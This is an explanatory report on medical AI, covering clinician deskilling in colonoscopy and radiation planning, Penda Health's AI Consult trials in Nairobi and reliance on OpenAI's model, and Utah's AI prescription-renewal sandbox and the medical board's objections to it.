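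Finally, *g* depends on skill, because the software can mark only what the camera shows. The doctor still has to look behind folds in the bowel and notice when the AI has missed something. If an AI finds 90% of adenomas and the doctor spots 70% of the ones it misses, together they miss 3%. If the doctor gets worse and spots only 40% of the AI's misses, they miss 6%, even though the AI is working normally.

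### Cancer specialists and "intuition rust"

Nearly 75% of clinicians worry about deskilling, according to an industry survey cited by the Association of American Medical Colleges. Most of them do work that has no measure like colonoscopy's detection rate, so a loss of skill could go unnoticed for years.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of cancer specialists who had started using AI to plan radiation treatment. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, hospital administrators and dosimetrists, who work out how to aim the radiation at a tumour. Planning became 15% faster, and the plans were slightly better.

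After a few months, some participants became uneasy. "My intuition is rusting," said one senior doctor, who used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan. A dosimetrist who had normally made three or four plans by hand now often stopped after one or two, because the AI's plan looked good enough. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand, which the researchers call a "use-now, pay-later effect".

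Most of this evidence is self-reported. The researchers informally asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and they took longer than they used to, but there was no comparison group. The study recorded no harm to patients. One administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" A doctor's answer was that the AI might fail after they had forgotten how to think.

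The participants also disagreed about what to do with the time that AI saved. One administrator said the hospital's board wanted productivity to rise by 20%. Several clinicians wanted to use the time to practise without AI and review one another's work. Treating more patients now leaves less time for practice, but setting aside that time makes some patients wait longer.

### Trainees who learn with AI

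An experienced doctor may notice her intuition getting worse, but a trainee who has always used AI has no experience of working without it to compare against. In the radiation study, experienced staff ignored the AI in unusual cases, while less experienced staff sometimes trusted it too much, even in complex cases.

The evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors in Poland who had trained with and without AI, and concluded that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented people could explain the result. The Norwegian study doesn't settle the question either, because even its least experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used the software.

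Studies of other kinds of learning are less encouraging. Life's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026), a Hungarian press report, covers an experiment with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The Independent Singapore's *The AI shortcut* describes a study by Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues, in which people practised questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Those who practised with an AI had more trouble answering correctly once it was taken away, and they skipped more questions than people who had never had it.

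The type of help may explain some of the difference. A trainee can learn what she missed when software draws a box around a polyp, but she may learn very little if it gives her a finished diagnosis. Some medical AI, including a system in Nairobi clinics, appears to teach the clinicians who use it, so never-skilling isn't inevitable. But nobody has followed a large group of doctors from medical school to independent practice to see what they can do without AI.

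### When losing a skill is acceptable

Doctors have let skills decline before. Surgeons used to operate on the abdomen mainly by cutting it open, but many now work through small holes with a camera, sometimes with a robot's help. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that younger colleagues who had trained this way wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they don't need to, because better technology lets them treat many complications without open surgery.

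Chehade takes this as a reason for optimism about AI. His example shows that a skill can decline without harming patients, as long as the new method can also handle the emergencies that used to require the old one. But some severe injuries still require surgeons to open the abdomen, so hospitals have to keep people who can do it. And before the technology improved, a patient with a complication could have had a surgeon who wasn't skilled enough in the old method.

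Surgeons who gave up open operations learned another way of operating, so they could still treat patients themselves. By contrast, a doctor who gives up looking for polyps comes to rely on a company's software, and she has no newer skill to use if the company withdraws it.

A skill is safe to lose if its replacement is reliable even when things go wrong, and if enough people keep the skill for the remaining cases. Finding polyps doesn't meet that standard yet, because the AI still depends on a careful doctor to point the camera. If a future system could steer the camera through the whole bowel and find nearly everything, it would make sense to let most doctors lose the skill. An expert who commented on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre put that argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but also said that a biased AI could make its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody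 supervised it.

### Practising without AI

The most common suggestion is for doctors to work regularly without AI. Siddique recommends this for colonoscopy. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, participants wanted a plan that required clinicians to do a certain amount of work unaided. One participant in Ehsan and colleagues' study, who compares the practice to sharpening a blade, already makes at least one radiation plan a week by hand.

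After they began using AI, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than anyone is likely to recommend for practice, and their detection rate on those examinations fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, switching it off from time to time is not enough to preserve doctors' skill.

Practice might work better if doctors found out what they had missed. A hospital could record an examination done without AI, run the software on the video afterwards and show the doctor any polyps she had overlooked. This would also reveal whether she was getting worse at finding them. In the radiation study, one physicist's team made a game of predicting the AI's plan before seeing it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. He thought this kept them sharp, but nobody measured whether it did.

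Greengrass suggests another option, which is for doctors to give their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Life reports an American study of 70 doctors working on written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who got it as a second opinion averaged 82%, and those who used conventional resources averaged 75%. Asking doctors to think first therefore preserved seven of the ten points that AI added. Losing the other three would be a fairly small sacrifice if thinking first keeps doctors competent, but the study didn't test whether it does.

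Ehsan and colleagues tried adding a display that showed what participants' own colleagues had decided in similar cases and why. Participants said it helped them resist following the AI blindly and keep their manual skills sharp, though this is only what they reported. Some hospitals are trying to prevent the problem earlier. The American hospital system Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*.

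Mori said in a report carried by Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". AI researchers seem to pay the problem little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences, which published about 18,000 papers in 2025 alone, and found none on deskilling. Their keyword search may have missed some, and medical journals do publish on the subject.

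A good trial could be a manageable size. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then test them all with the AI off. By the usual formula, detecting a six-point difference in a rate of about 25% takes roughly 830 examinations in each group (16 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.06²). The real number would be higher because one doctor's examinations tend to resemble each other, but the Norwegian study included 5,013. The same design could test a remedy by giving half of the AI users regular practice with feedback.

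If AI does help doctors find more of the dangerous growths, some patients will be worse off when doctors practise without it. If it raises detection by six percentage points, about one in every 17 people examined without it would have an adenoma missed that it would have helped to find. Patients should know when the AI is off and be able to ask for it. Doctors could avoid most of the problem by practising on recorded examinations, or by searching without AI first and then switching it on for a second look before the patient leaves.

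## AI advice in Nairobi clinics and dependence on outside help

The colonoscopy software in Poland searches for polyps alongside the doctor. After doctors there started using it, they found fewer adenomas when working without it than they had before. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI to check clinicians' work after they have done it, which might protect or even improve their skills. But the AI model belongs to OpenAI, an American company, so the clinics could lose access to it for reasons that have nothing to do with Kenyan patients.

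### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officers may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to ask.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the program clinicians use for their notes. Whenever a clinician finishes a section, such as the patient's history or the diagnosis, the program sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. An answer usually comes back within about three seconds. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell means it has a suggestion, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning pops up, and she has to acknowledge it before going on, but she doesn't have to follow it.

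Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow box displayed AI advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

The AI flagged a number in the notes, but Njeri still had to examine the boy and recognise the sound. Polyp software analyses the same image the doctor sees, whereas AI Consult receives only what the clinician writes down, so it may have no record of a patient's chest pain if she doesn't ask about it.

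She also has to make her own attempt before she sees the AI's comments, the order Greengrass recommends for diagnostic software. A redesign could easily reverse that order. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University suggested to Michigan Public that a better AI could draft the notes for clinicians to edit, giving them time to see more patients. But clinicians would then get less practice working out a case from the beginning.

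### Fewer errors, but no proven benefit to patients

Penda and OpenAI jointly ran the first large study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Between January and April 2025, Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The researchers compared 20,589 visits with the tool to 18,990 without it. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

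After a month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues. The published figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 50%, compared with 57%. That is a useful improvement, though treatment errors were still common. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000.

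Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The panel saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI wrote longer ones. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis, which is a good reason to want an independent trial.

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients went elsewhere for help was also an unreliable guide to the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so, perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

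Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues looked more closely at patients' health in a later trial, funded by the Gates Foundation and reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failures included return visits with unresolved symptoms, missed diagnoses and deaths.

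After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that AI helped. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of failures, which is a large effect to expect from comments on a clinician's notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

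Six Kenyan family doctors judged that clinicians with AI Consult recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. The evidence that AI Consult improves clinicians' decisions is therefore fairly good, but its effect on patients' health is still uncertain.

The AI can also give bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version that Penda used in 2024. They found harmful advice in 115 records, or 7.8%, and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final notes. Penda's own audit of 100 visits had found no harmful advice, although at a rate of 7.8% about eight cases would be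 expected. An organisation that builds a tool should not be the only one to judge its safety.

### Whether clinicians and patients can say no

Clinicians have the final say over treatment, but in the first study they were under some pressure to respond to the AI's warnings. Penda measured how often each clinician left a red warning unresolved, told them how they compared with colleagues and coached them to respond. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%.

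The coaching seems to have helped. In the first month, before it began, clinicians with AI made only 4% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, which could be due to chance. But a clinician who knows that her employer counts ignored warnings may follow one she thinks is wrong. Penda could reduce that risk by counting only the warnings a senior doctor agrees she should have followed.

The patients in the first study had signed Penda's general consent form, which covers the use of their data in research, and the ethics committee did not require separate consent. In the later trial, researchers told patients about the AI and asked for their consent, and 322 people declined. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit, so it was largely up to Penda whether to use it in everyday care.

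In the first study, AI Consult ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group so that researchers could see which warnings it would have given. A young adult in that group with chest pain died after the AI produced several red warnings that the clinician could not see. An infant in the AI group also died after red warnings recommended oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Nobody knows whether either patient would have lived if a clinician had followed the advice. A comparison group is necessary to find out whether warnings help, but a senior clinician could have watched for the most serious warnings and stepped in.

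### Whether clinicians learned from it

At the start of the first study, 45% of visits in the AI group had at least one red warning when the model first checked a section of the notes. By the end, the rate had fallen to 35%. It stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group, where nobody saw the warnings.

Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, and they may be right. The first warning about a prescription comes after the clinician has written it, so a fall in first warnings suggests that clinicians were making fewer mistakes. If they had become lazy and left the AI to catch their errors, first warnings should have become more common. One clinician wrote that the tool "sharpens my skills."

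However, the AI was grading the work of clinicians who had learned from it. They may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned to write notes that GPT-4o rates highly. Penda's coaching may also account for some of what they learned. Most importantly, the AI stayed on throughout, so the study could not show how well they would do after losing it.

As with colonoscopy, only a test with the AI off could settle this. In this invented example, clinicians who have never used AI make treatment errors in 50% of visits:

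| What happened to regular users of AI | Errors with AI on | Errors with AI off |
|---|---|---|
| They learned from it | 40% | 45% |
| It supported them but taught them nothing | 40% | 50% |
| They lost skill | 40% | 55% |

All three groups look equally good while the AI is working. In the first row, clinicians would keep half of the ten-point improvement if they lost the tool, at least for a while. In the last row, patients who came while the AI was down would get worse care than if the clinic had never used it.

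A good test would also include illnesses that the AI had never warned a clinician about, to show whether she had learned to reason better or only remembered particular warnings. New graduates would need a separate test, because they may never have learned to work without the AI. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that long reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills and call for research on which designs prevent this.

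### If OpenAI raises its price, changes the model or leaves

Penda's managers are already reluctant to work without the tool. In *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*, Park (2025) quotes Penda's head of medical services, Sarah Kiptinness, as saying that many clinicians feel AI Consult "has to stay". Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, said, "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this."

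Wanting to keep a tool is not the same as depending on it, and Penda could probably still manage without this one.

A higher price would be the easiest problem to deal with. In the trial, using the model cost about 4 US cents per patient, or roughly $16,000 a year for all of Penda's visits. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, so the price could more than triple before cancelling out that saving, not counting the cost of maintaining the rest of the system. A tenfold rise would cost Penda an extra $144,000 a year, which might make it look for another supplier.

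On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down two versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It gave customers three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires it to act sooner. Penda may already have switched, since it designed AI Consult to work with any model.

Penda spent a long time adjusting how readily the tool gives warnings, because clinicians stop reading them if there are too many. A newer model might well give better advice, but it might also upset that balance. The trial's results, which came out in mid-2026, apply only to the version the researchers tested. A model's owner may be about to withdraw it by the time anyone knows how well it works in a clinic.

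If OpenAI left Kenya, Penda could switch to another company's model or run a freely available one itself. It has also used an older system that relied on fixed rules and no AI. Within a year of introducing that system and making other improvements, Penda raised the share of care that followed national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The rules covered only some common conditions, but they would be much better than nothing.

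The danger would be greater for people who had no clinician to fall back on. Park suggests that tools like AI Consult could help social workers and others without medical training provide care. That would probably improve care in a village that has never had a clinical officer. But if the government had stopped training clinical officers because the AI seemed good enough, losing the AI would leave patients worse off than they were before it arrived.

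### What happened when American aid stopped

In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million programme that aims to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and their communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Adegoke (2026) noted in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that the announcement came about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The shutdown is a recent example of what can happen when health services suddenly lose outside help.

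The United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025 and said in March that it had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes. That spring the World Health Organization (WHO) surveyed 108 of its country offices. About 70% reported disruption to health services, and a third reported critical shortages of medicines and other health products.

WHO staff saw these things happening, but the best-known figures for deaths come from models. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) projected in *The Lancet* that the cuts could lead to about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. They estimated how many deaths USAID's spending had prevented and worked out what would happen without it. The total should be lower if governments or other donors replace much of the money.

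Some governments spent more of their own money. Nigeria's parliament added $200 million to the country's health budget for 2025. South Africa's treasury released 753 million rand, or about $42 million, but that was less than a tenth of what the United States had been spending each year on HIV in the country. South Africa already bought most of its own HIV drugs, so many patients could still get their pills even though clinics had lost staff who tested people and helped them stay on treatment.

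Losing an AI adviser would do less damage in the short run than losing American aid. The aid paid for medicines and nurses, and nurses are harder to replace than software. AI advice costs very little per patient, and a clinic can get it from another supplier if its own software allows the switch. Without the AI, Penda's clinicians would still be at work with the same medicines.

In the long run, though, AI could do damage that money cannot quickly repair. If donated pills stop coming, a government that finds the money can buy more, and nurses will still know how to hand them out. But a clinician who has relied on AI and forgotten how to diagnose meningitis would need time and teaching to relearn it. And if 1,000 clinics use the same model, a single bad update could affect all of them on the same day.

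### Learning to make vaccines

Outsiders can also try to make their help unnecessary. During the COVID-19 pandemic, poorer countries waited for rich ones to sell or donate vaccines. In 2021 WHO and its partners set up a programme in South Africa to teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make their own mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for the body to make a harmless piece of a virus.

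By early 2022 Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, had made a laboratory-scale copy of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine from public information, without Moderna's help. The programme then began sharing the method with 15 partners around the world, including one in Kenya. But by the end of 2025 it had not produced an approved vaccine, and demand for COVID-19 vaccines had collapsed.

The programme has protected far fewer people than donated doses did. Its supporters can reply that its purpose is to prepare for the next pandemic, when trained staff and working laboratories may save months. That depends on keeping the staff busy and the factories open until then, so the partners need other vaccines to make and customers to buy them.

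Donated doses and local factories serve different purposes, and a country can accept the doses while it builds the factory. Clinics can also combine outside help with local work when they use AI. Penda and the company that supplies its records software built most of AI Consult, including the warnings and the instructions that adapt it to Kenyan guidelines. Only the model comes from OpenAI. Few African clinics could train their own model, but they don't need to if they know how to test and replace the ones they use.

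### When dependence is tolerable

Every health service depends on outsiders for something, and most couldn't make their own scanners or antibiotics. Dependence is tolerable when people could lose the help without serious harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses much larger dangers, but one of its points also applies to clinics. People can hand work to AI without becoming powerless if they keep the right to decide, have a replacement for the AI, and have institutions that can change the arrangement.

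Penda's substitute would be a second model it had already tried on old cases. Finding one after losing the first might take months, and a child with malaria can't wait that long. A contract could require longer notice and limit price rises, but it would help little if the supplier went bankrupt or a government forced it to leave.

The harm from losing the AI would depend on the clinicians' own skill. Penda has about 33,000 visits a month. If AI Consult failed for a month and clinicians went back to their old standard, about 2,400 more visits would have treatment errors than with the AI working. Care would be no worse than before Penda had the tool. If the clinicians' own error rate had also risen by as much as the AI had lowered it, the number would be 4,800, and half of those errors would be ones they wouldn't have made if they had never used the tool.

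Nobody can know which of these to expect without a test. Penda could turn the AI off in one clinic for a week, but on the same figures about 35 patients would get worse treatment as a result. A safer test would be to run the AI silently again and send its red warnings to a senior clinician, who could step in before the patient left. Penda would learn how well its staff manage alone, and the staff would get some practice.

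Preparations like these cost money that a clinic could spend on patients, so they should be proportionate to the harm of losing the AI. Even if they doubled the model's cost to 8 cents per patient, Penda's patients would save more than that on antibiotics. A clinic that uses AI only to tidy its letters hardly needs a plan for losing it, but one that intends to replace its clinicians with AI should have a plan before the first of them leaves.

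## AI prescribing in Utah and the dispute over who may allow it

At Penda Health in Nairobi, clinicians choose a treatment and an AI comments on it. Utah is testing the reverse, in which software from the company Doctronic decides whether to renew a patient's prescription and a doctor checks the decision. If the results are good enough, the state will let doctors check fewer and fewer of these decisions. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme after it had started and asked the state to stop it, but the state refused.

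### How Utah relaxed its rules

In a regulatory sandbox, a government relaxes certain rules for a company for a limited time and under supervision. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024 and set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can relax a rule only if the regulator responsible for the industry also signs. For AI prescribing, that regulator was the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

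Only licensed professionals may prescribe drugs in Utah, and the programme did not change that law. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the division promises not to act against Doctronic when its AI renews a prescription, or against the doctors named on the renewals, as long as the company follows the terms. Harmed patients can still sue.

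Officials signed the agreement in October 2025. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the service opened in December, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. It covered 192 drugs, many of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excluded injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as opioids. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician wrote the original, but it may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

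A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks her record in a national prescription database in case a doctor has since changed the dose. The AI then asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, what else she takes and whether she has any new symptoms or allergies. If her answers fit the guidelines, the renewal goes to her pharmacy labeled as coming from an AI, and she pays $4. If they don't, a doctor who works for Doctronic takes over. The patient can ask for a human doctor at any point, and so can a pharmacist who has doubts.

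Under the original terms, a doctor had to approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every renewal afterwards, and from then on they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The office later made this stricter by requiring doctors to check the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs in advance. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

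The change makes rare mistakes easier to catch. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 500, the chance of finding no such mistake would be 61% in 250 renewals but only about 1% in 2,250. A mistake that affected only one group of drugs, such as blood thinners, could still show up in only 250 renewals.

### What the doctors who checked it found

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when doctors were still checking every renewal in advance. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor.

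Press reports give two figures for how often doctors agreed with the recommended renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives 91%, the share of cases in which the first doctor to look thought renewal was appropriate. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 97%, the share of cases in which at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate.

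| Out of every 1,000 requests | |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought that was right | 193 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought it was too cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure favors the AI because the second doctor apparently reviewed only cases that the first had doubts about. The second review could therefore overturn the first doctor's objections but not the approvals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a sensible standard, but applying it fairly would also require a second doctor to review a sample of the renewals that the first approved.

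The doctors who did the checking worked for Doctronic, which had an interest in good results. The state has since begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If the AI had recommended 200 renewals, the 91% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

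Adam Oskowitz, the doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because the AI had often been too cautious. State officials said they were in no hurry for that change. A less cautious AI would save some patients a wait, but it might approve renewals that it now passes to a doctor, and the agreement rates from the first five months would no longer apply.

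After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the AI office. On its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most of them later.

### The medical board's objection

In a letter to the state dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the programme. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. The state also gives the April date, but the news agency AP dates the letter to March, perhaps because members had already complained in person at their meeting that month.

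They wrote that the board learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In their view, each renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor has to consider whether the drug still works, whether the dose is right and whether it now interacts badly with something else. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce rejected the board's call to halt the programme in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the programme before it began, and that it was safe because a doctor still approved every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory, criticised it for acting outside a public meeting, and invited it to look at the data as they came in. The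 department also said that state law didn't require it to consult the board, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*.

The state had a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension. While a doctor approved every renewal, the programme was not very different from an online clinic with a long questionnaire. Its answer about consultation was weaker, because it could easily have asked the board in advance, and it did not say in its reply whether the professionals it did consult had favoured going ahead.

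Some of the doctors' worries were also justified. Sixteen days after the letter, the AI office proposed in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats and one of the two heart drugs that turned out to be deadly in London's example. The office also proposed that people on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. It has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills.

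The office also found problems in the company's terms of service, which officials could have read before the first patient signed up. Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted both provisions removed for renewals.

The hardest problem in the memorandum was missing medical records. The AI has access to a list of the drugs a patient has collected, but usually not to her blood tests or her doctor's notes. The office admitted that these records matter most in long-term illness, which the programme treats. It still decided that Doctronic should encourage but not require patients to share their records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It also noted that online clinics renew prescriptions without full records, and that a Utah pharmacist can give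 an emergency refill without asking a doctor.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks doctors read the whole file before every renewal. But an emergency refill is a stopgap from a pharmacist who may know the patient, whereas Doctronic could renew her prescription several times before she sees anyone about it.

### An AI that starts treatment

Utah went further on 5 October 2026, when it announced that an app from Nolla Health could prescribe acne medicine to people who had never taken it. Patients photograph their face from five angles and answer questions about their health. The AI scores how severe the acne is, chooses a treatment and, once the early checks are over, sends the prescription straight to a pharmacy, still under a clinician's name.

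HealthDay (2026) reports that the app can prescribe only eight medicines, all for the skin, and that their usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app costs about $5 a month, plus about $50 a month for medicines mixed to order, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. Under rules the state calls "hard stops", it must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

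Utah had also approved a third company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The terms for Legion Health and Nolla are stricter in one respect than Doctronic's. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes Legion Health's terms, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises Nolla's.

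| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start and renew eight acne medicines |
| Doctors check in advance | First 250 renewals in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors check every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | A sample, plus any incidents | At least 10% a month |
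| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | A benchmark with no stated pass mark | Over 98%, then 99% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's agreement rate is 91% by one count, which would fail both of the other companies' tests, and 97% by another, which would pass Nolla's but not Legion's. The three systems do different jobs, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but a company should not be able to choose how agreement is counted after seeing the results.

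The value of Nolla's ban on missed hard stops depends on how many patients should trigger one. If ten of the first 100 patients were pregnant or otherwise unsuitable, an AI that missed a quarter of such people would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. Doctors could test the app much better by giving it several hundred invented patients it should refuse. An app with a perfect score on that test could still prescribe to a woman who didn't know she was pregnant.

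The medical board had more influence this time. According to HealthDay, Nolla was the first company to meet the board before getting approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The board now has a working group that regularly meets the AI office, and the office asked for the board's help with about 40 more proposals. These changes address much of the April complaint, though the board still cannot veto a programme.

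### Whether the choice belongs to the patient

At the March meeting, board members heard that individual doctors could not opt out of the Doctronic programme. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told them it was a "direct-to-consumer offering" and that the decision was up to the patient.

Mill would have had some sympathy with Boyd, because an adult who can weigh the risks of renewing her blood pressure pills is deciding about her own body. The list of excluded drugs strengthens the point because it covers those most likely to harm other people, such as opioids, which patients can sell, and antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria. The argument does not cover patients who cannot decide for themselves or measures that affect a whole community.

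However, prescription laws already restrict a patient's choice for her own good. If her choice were enough, she could buy the pills without anyone's approval. Utah still requires approval for her request and has only changed what may give it. Her wish to use the AI does not show that the AI is good at deciding which requests to approve.

Doctors have a stronger claim to be heard on a renewal than to veto it. Suppose a doctor stopped a drug last week because her patient's kidneys were failing, but the pharmacy records still list the prescription as active. Doctronic could message the doctor and hold the renewal for a day in case she had a medical reason to object. The doctor could then warn the patient, but could not stop the patient from using a competitor.

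Doctors also use renewals to get people into the clinic. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford University warns that patients who renew through an AI may miss preventive care. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told AP that he often finds a patient's health has changed after six months. But refusing to renew someone's pills until she comes in for an unrelated check-up is paternalistic, and she may go without them if she can't get an appointment. A reminder would be a better way to get her in, and the agreement already limits how many renewals she can have before seeing a clinician.

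Supporters of medical AI suspect doctors of protecting their income. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI licensing, told AP that the opposition came mainly from economic fears. Doctors do lose paid visits when software renews prescriptions, so their claims should be checked carefully, but they can still be right. The state removed flecainide because of the safety concerns.

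### The company, the state and the federal regulator

Doctronic argues that people die because they don't get their medicine. Its other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulties in getting a prescription. Utah has about 1% of the country's population, so on these figures those difficulties would cause about 375 deaths a year there. The AI could prevent only some of them, because Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford the drug. But saving even 50 lives a year would be a large benefit for such cheap software, and a long suspension would mean losing some of that benefit.

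The company had little evidence about renewals when it started. Its own scientists had compared the AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases, where the AI gave the same main diagnosis as the doctors in 81% and a compatible treatment plan in 99.2%. But urgent care is different from renewing a prescription, and nobody independent had reviewed the study. Oskowitz called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review, but none of the published results comes close to supporting that.

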